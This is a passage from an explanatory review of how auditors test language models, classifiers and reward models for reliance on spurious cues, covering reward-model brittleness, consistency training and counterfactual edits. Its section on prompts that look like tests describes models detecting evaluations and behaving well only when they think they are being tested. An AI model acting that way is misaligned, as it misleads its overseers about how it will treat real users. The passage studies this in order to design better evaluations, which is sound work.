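| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is a poor measure of how often it makes such errors, because the benchmark contains only questions it had already got wrong. It would have scored zero if it had repeated every answer. This choice of questions also makes comparisons with other models unfair, as with CounterAnimal. Error bars also need care because there are only 124 original images, and *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual formulas make error bars too narrow for test sets smaller than a few hundred items.

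Generating images was a sensible way to check the annotators' guesses, but ten images per group is very few. If a model were right on 60% of images with or without a cue, chance would produce a drop in accuracy of 30 points or more about 13% of the time. With three models whose errors are independent, about a third of harmless cues would pass. Nearly two thirds passed (124 of 194), so many of the cues probably do mislead at least one model.

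Comparing accuracy with that on ordinary questions doesn't isolate the cue's effect, because those questions differ in many other ways. Accuracy on generated images without the cue would be a better baseline, although the pairs still aren't exact, because the image generator made each image from a separate description.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the generated images and tested it on cues it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on the original images for those cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had been using shortcuts to answer some of the ordinary questions. A simpler possibility is that it learned to avoid obvious answers, since they were wrong in every training image. Adding training images where the umbrella does mean rain would help to tell these explanations apart.

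### Reward models and model judges

A reward model can also favour an answer for the wrong reasons, such as its length or bullet points. Reber and colleagues measured how much such features change the score. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether small edits change which answer scores higher. It takes pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and edits them in ways that should preserve the ranking. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" should still score higher than "Sydney" after the tester adds stray punctuation or an irrelevant sentence.

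All the top reward models on RewardBench were brittle under such edits. But some of the edits are machine-made paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, so a few may have changed which answer is better.

Checking only the ranking can also hide a bias. Suppose a reward model gives "Canberra" 3 points and "Sydney" 1, and padding the wrong answer raises its score by 1.5. The right answer still ranks first, 3 to 2.5, so the model passes even though it rewards padding. The auditor should therefore also report the change in score.

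Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to fix the problem with a training method called Crome. It uses two kinds of added pairs:

- In a causal pair, a language model makes an answer better or worse in one relevant respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- In a neutral pair, two answers appear with an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

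The second kind makes up for a flaw in the first. When the language model removes facts from an answer about vaccines, it also shortens the answer, so the reward model could learn to prefer longer answers. Crome pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question, such as one about baking bread. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model should not score the longer one higher. This works without anyone identifying length as a spurious feature.

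These are the average accuracies for one version of the experiment, in which all three reward models started from the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

| Training method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

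Crome did best on both benchmarks, but the edits reduced its accuracy nearly as much as they reduced RRM's. Most of its lead over RRM on the edited answers was also present on the unedited ones, so Crome may be better at judging quality in general without being much less sensitive to these edits. reWordBench had not yet been released, so Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed it from its paper and from correspondence, and their figures may not match other people's.

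The neutral pairs have a weakness too, because a reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic but still reward it when they are on-topic. In another version, a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style, and the reward model learned to score the two equally. That version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

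The team then had reward models pick the best of 32 responses to each prompt, and asked GPT-4 to compare the picks. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. But GPT-4 may have its own biases about length or format. An auditor can test a judge the same way as a reward model, by padding one of the two answers and counting how often the verdict changes. Crome also did better at picking correct solutions to GSM8K math problems, which is more convincing because those solutions can be checked without a judge's preferences.

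### Prompts that look like tests

A model's behavior can also depend on cues that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when a prompt looks like an evaluation, its results won't predict how it behaves with real users. Auditors can check for this by giving the model two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing its behavior.

That comparison is hard to make. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The environment may look artificial, for example because the files are obviously fake. Or the task itself may reveal that it is a test, because models are probably not yet doing high-stakes work of that kind. To distinguish these reasons, the institute collected records of its own staff using the coding assistant Claude Code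 for real work, and asked models whether such records came from an evaluation. More convincing fake files can fix the first problem, but the institute says the second may be unavoidable.

Telling the model that it is in real use may not work, because the style of the text could override that statement. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) combined different system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message, with different writing styles. When the system prompt said that the model was dealing with real users, models still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time.

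This weakens the conclusions testers can draw from either result. If behaviour stays the same, the new prompt may not have made the situation look real. If behaviour changes, the model may be responding to the wording or to what the researcher seems to want, rather than to the absence of a test.

A rough correction is possible for the first problem. Suppose that changing the system prompt lowers the share of runs in which the model identifies a test from 90% to 40%, and raises the rate of bad behaviour by 10 percentage points. If the prompt affects behaviour only by changing whether the model identifies a test, then not identifying the test raises the rate of bad behaviour by 10/0.5 = 20 points. That assumption is hard to defend, because a new system prompt can affect behaviour in many other ways.

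A model's reports about its situation are also an imperfect measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model. But this didn't necessarily predict whether a model would mention the test or how strongly the information would affect its output. The two sets of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, so the classifiers may have picked up on those differences.

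Auditors can reduce such differences by keeping the task fixed and editing only the details that suggest a test, such as a placeholder name or an unrealistically tidy folder. They also need a baseline edit that changes about as much text without making the prompt look more or less like a test.

Test designers have to decide what the right response is in each setting. Deleting a fake database is harmless, so a model that refuses in real use but complies in an obvious simulation may be behaving sensibly. It is better to test the model's report on whether its work succeeded, because that should be honest in both settings.

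## Why a model can pass and still rely on a spurious feature

An audit can use sound edits and plenty of pairs, find no change in the model's answers, and still miss reliance on a spurious feature. When the auditor edits one cue, the model may get the same information from another, or the auditor may not have tested the relevant feature or context. Different internal processes can also produce the same answers, and a developer may have trained the model to pass that test.

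### Cues that stand in for each other

Suppose a model reads biographies and answers "nurse" if it finds a woman's name or the word "she", whatever work the text describes. An auditor takes a biography with both cues and changes the name to a man's. The answer stays the same because the pronoun is still "she". The auditor then restores the name and changes the pronoun to "he", but the woman's name is enough to keep the answer at "nurse". The answer changes only when the auditor changes both cues at once.

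The table compares this model with three others. The first three edits start from a biography with both cues, and the last two start from one with neither.

| The model uses | Remove name | Remove pronoun | Remove both | Add name | Add pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The name only | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Either cue | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
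| Both cues together | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |

If the auditor removes one cue at a time, the model that uses either cue looks exactly like the model that uses neither. Let f(a, b) be 1 if the answer is "nurse" and 0 otherwise, where a and b are 1 when the name and the pronoun are present. For the model that uses either cue, the effects are:

- removing the name: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0
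- removing the pronoun: f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0
- removing both: f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1

The effect of changing several cues at once equals the sum of their single effects only when the cues act independently. Single edits can't show whether they do, so the auditor needs joint edits.

Partial redundancy is harder to notice. If 90% of the biographies with a woman's name also contain "she", removing the name changes 10% of the answers. An auditor might report a weak effect, even though the name determines the answer in every biography written in the first person.

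Testing every combination of ten cues would take 1,023 edited versions of each text. Removing all ten together, as UNMASK did with its patterns, and then putting them back one at a time takes only 11. Removing each cue one at a time from the original adds ten more versions and catches most models that respond only when two cues appear together. It also helps when two cues push the answer in opposite directions, because removing both might leave the answer unchanged. Larger edits alter more of the text, so they need to be compared with a baseline edit of similar size.

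### Features nobody named and contexts nobody sampled

Joint edits work only on cues the auditor has thought of. If the auditor knows about names but not pronouns, and so edits only the names, the model that uses either cue still passes because the pronouns are unchanged.

Even a large sample limits the flip rate only for the edit the auditor made and for inputs like the ones sampled. Suppose 300 random pairs of photographs produce no flips. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if all the photographs were taken in daylight, the result gives no limit for photographs taken at night.

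Auditors can sample inputs from the setting where people will use the model, vary the wording and position of each cue, and search the model's mistakes for features they hadn't considered. None of this makes the list of features complete, so the audit report should list the features and contexts the audit covered.

### The same answers from different processes

The test can't distinguish a classifier that never uses the spurious feature from one that ignores it only in edited images, because both can give the same answer to every edited image. The imagined X-ray classifier that detected the generator's grid is an example of the second kind.

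The difference doesn't affect claims about the tested inputs, but it matters for predicting what the model will do on other inputs or after further training. An auditor with access to the model's internals can get more evidence through patching, which means running the model on both versions of an input, copying some internal values from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. This shows which parts of the network carry the effect of the edit. But as with redundant cues in the input, if two parts of the network can each carry the cue, patching either one alone may not change the answer.

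### Training a model to ignore hints

A developer who knows the test can train on it. *Consistency training* does this openly: it trains a language model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", that points to an answer without giving evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of this training:

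- BCT trains the model on prompts with a cue, using the answers it gave without the cue as targets.
- ACT pushes the model's internal values on the prompt with the cue towards those on the prompt without it.
- AttCT does the same for attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences another.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

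They applied all four to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training cue came before the question, and 239 of the cues pointed to the correct answer.

They then tested the models on 400 new questions with six wordings of the cue in four positions. To measure harmful cue following, they took the questions a model answered correctly without a cue and counted how often a wrong cue made it give the suggested answer. The table shows how much of the harmful cue following each method removed. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original.

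| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
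| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

An auditor who tested only wrong cues in the trained position would have reported that training removed 72% to 97% of the problem (the first column of figures). Yet Llama with ACT still followed about 59% of wrong cues at the end of the prompt, down from 64% before training. Cues after the options were stronger before training, but Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared only cues that the original model had followed at similar rates.

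Gemma's results with RMCT also overstate the improvement. Gemma answered D on about half of the questions when there was no cue, and a model that tends to answer D will seem to resist cues for A, B and C. By a stricter count that allowed for this, RMCT removed only 18% of harmful cue following when the cue came just after the options, and 10% when it came at the end.

Resistance to one kind of cue didn't always carry over to others. After BCT, both models more often followed a cue that consisted of an argument for a wrong option. Llama's rate rose from 51% to 74%.

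### Correct cues lose their influence too

To see whether the trained models could still benefit from a good suggestion, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training when it had no cue. They added either a cue for the correct answer or one for another wrong answer, always before the options. These are the shares of cues the models followed, before and after training:

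| Model and method | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The remaining influence may be selective, since Gemma with RMCT follows 11% of correct cues and only 4% of wrong ones, but both rates are low.

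Whether this is a fault depends on how reliable the cues will be in use. Only about 20% of the training cues were correct, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so ignoring them was sensible. Users' suggestions may be correct much more often. If users are right on 80% of the questions that Llama gets wrong by itself, their suggestions would have led it to the correct answer on 0.8 × 66%, or 53%, of those questions before ACT, but on only 14% afterwards. The training helps on other questions, where the model knows the answer and a wrong suggestion would have misled it. A two-sided test would measure both this benefit and the loss on questions the model gets wrong by itself.

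Changing the training data helped BCT work across cue positions but did not make it selective against wrong cues. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training cues over all four positions, BCT also worked at the end of the prompt, though on Llama this halved its effect in the first position. They also tried using the correct answers to choose BCT's targets, so that the model would learn to accept correct cues. Gemma's rate of following correct cues still fell slightly more than its rate of following wrong ones, and both fell less than under ordinary BCT. They consider another group's method more promising because it uses cues that are correct half of the time and rewards the correct answer whether or not the cue supports it.

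### What patching found inside the models

In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that carry cues to the answer. They then tested whether these heads still contributed to the errors that remained after training. They patched the heads, replacing their values with those from the same prompt without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method, while patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Before that training, patching the same heads had corrected 82% of errors on Gemma and 65% on Llama.

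This is good evidence that the training didn't remove the mechanism. But the test covered only questions on which a cue still changed the answer, so it can't show what happens on the questions the training fixed. Most of the remaining errors also came from kinds of cue that weren't in the training data, where one would expect the old mechanism to survive. For the trained cue alone, patching still restored 72% to 97%, though one of those figures is based on only five errors.

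In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by copying the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, but copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to work mainly by changing what reaches the heads. The experiment couldn't test RMCT, which also changes other weights.

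A surviving mechanism might make the old behaviour easy to bring back. When Gupta and colleagues trained the models further on harmless instructions, cue following increased, but it also increased in the original models. After they subtracted the original models' increase, none of the Gemma models showed a clear relapse.

Both models are small, and they answered with a single letter, although BCT and RMCT were meant for models that reason first. Each method also kept its inventors' settings, which may explain some of the differences between methods. The researchers scored 27 predictions they had written down beforehand, and 14 held. None of these covered the comparison of correct and wrong cues on the same questions, though the researchers had correctly predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less. The study is strong evidence that a narrow test can miss these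 faults, but much weaker evidence about how large they would be in a current commercial model.

### Training towards counterfactual invariance

Two other proposals from October 2026 also try to make language models ignore irrelevant features. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) motivate their proposal by testing one reward model on identical answers to prompts that differed only in the user's or subject's race or gender. The model scored the answer higher under the "white" prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 74%.

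A constant preference like this does no harm in the kind of reinforcement learning used, which compares answers only within the same prompt. But answers also scored relatively better under the prompt that produced them, so the training rewards a model for tailoring its advice to race or gender.

Their preferred remedy is to add a penalty. Let x and x′ be a pair of prompts, such as one about a woman and one about a man, and let y and y′ be the model's answers. The reward is r, and τ is a set of rules that swaps words such as "she" and "he". The penalty is

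½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

The first term scores both sets of answers as if they were about the woman, and the second scores both as if they were about the man. If the model gives equally good advice in both cases, the penalty is zero. But differences can cancel in the averages, so a zero penalty doesn't guarantee that the advice is the same.

Demir and colleagues' evaluation avoids some of these faults. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs held out of training, and they included 379 pairs where race or gender should affect the answer, such as a request for notable female filmmakers. When training included such pairs, answer quality on them stayed close to its starting level. On the questions in a separate multiple-choice benchmark that require different treatment, though, the model gave fewer correct answers than one trained without the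 penalty.

One alternative they tested was to train the model to make similar predictions for each next word under both prompts. This did well on multiple-choice benchmarks but much worse in open-ended answers. Asked about the role of a "male change management executive", the model described ordinary management work. For a "female" one, it described gender inclusion as a central part of the job. The word-by-word predictions differed very little on average, but a few different words early in an answer can change the rest of it.

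The open-ended evaluation can also miss reliance on a spurious feature, because each of the three language models judging the answers saw only one answer at a time and had to infer what the other might say. If the tested model advised men to ask for a rise and women to take a course, each answer might look reasonable by itself. Human readers comparing the two answers side by side would be more likely to notice the difference.

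The training pairs are also narrow, since each changes one explicit description, and only between black and white or female and male. A real user's profile might reveal gender through a name, a pronoun and a club membership at once, but the word-swapping rules don't change names. The evaluation didn't test joint edits of such cues or examine the model's internals.

### Averaging over edited inputs

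Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model as it is and change how people use it. For each input, an editor creates one version for every value of the spurious feature. The model processes all of them, and the system averages the results:

f(x) = Σ wₛ M(τ(x, s)), summed over the values s

Here M is the model's predicted probability, τ(x, s) is the input edited to have value s, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a biography a 90% chance of describing a paralegal when it is about a woman and 50% when it is about a man. With equal weights, the system outputs 70% for both versions.

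If the editor is perfect and the averaging weights don't depend on the original gender value, the system is invariant to gender by construction. It would pass a swap test that used the same editor, even though the model inside it still relies on gender. A pass is therefore evidence only about the whole system, and anyone who uses the model without the averaging step will get predictions that rely on gender.

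Matton and colleagues prove that the best weights for estimating probabilities are the training frequencies of each feature value among texts with the same relevant content, so equal weights generally aren't the best. Under their assumptions, any fixed weights still rank the inputs in the best possible order, because changing the feature shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every input.

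They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models graded maths solutions that ended with an opinion such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, they sorted biographies into attorneys and paralegals, with gender as the spurious feature. After training on data with a strong spurious correlation, the models were tested on data where it was reversed. These are the average AUC scores when the training covered the whole text and when it covered only the answers:

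| Method | Maths, whole text | Biographies, whole text | Maths, answers only | Biographies, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Averaging, with weights chosen automatically | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Reversing the correlation is a demanding test because a model that relied mainly on the spurious feature would do worse than guessing, as the unaided models did. But any method that ignores the feature does well on this test. Like the consistency-trained models, the system would ignore an opinion even when it came from someone who knew the answer, and the test can't measure what is lost by doing so.

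The maths edits are exact, because a program replaces the final sentence. But they cover only three fixed sentences in one position, so the results don't show what would happen if a user expressed an opinion halfway through the solution.

To reverse the correlation in the biographies, Matton and colleagues had to change the gender in at least 228 of the 291 test biographies in each class, using the same editing procedure as the method. They also excluded paralegal biographies that the editor couldn't turn into male, female and neutral versions, so the test may be missing biographies whose clues to gender were hard to edit.

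Redundant cues would matter most in the biographies that the editor finds difficult. If the editor changes "she" to "he" and "president of her sorority" to "president of his sorority", a model that can infer gender from either the pronoun or the word "sorority" will give the same answer to both versions, so averaging the two answers will not remove the effect of gender. A fairer test would use unedited biographies of both genders, including those that the editor finds difficult.
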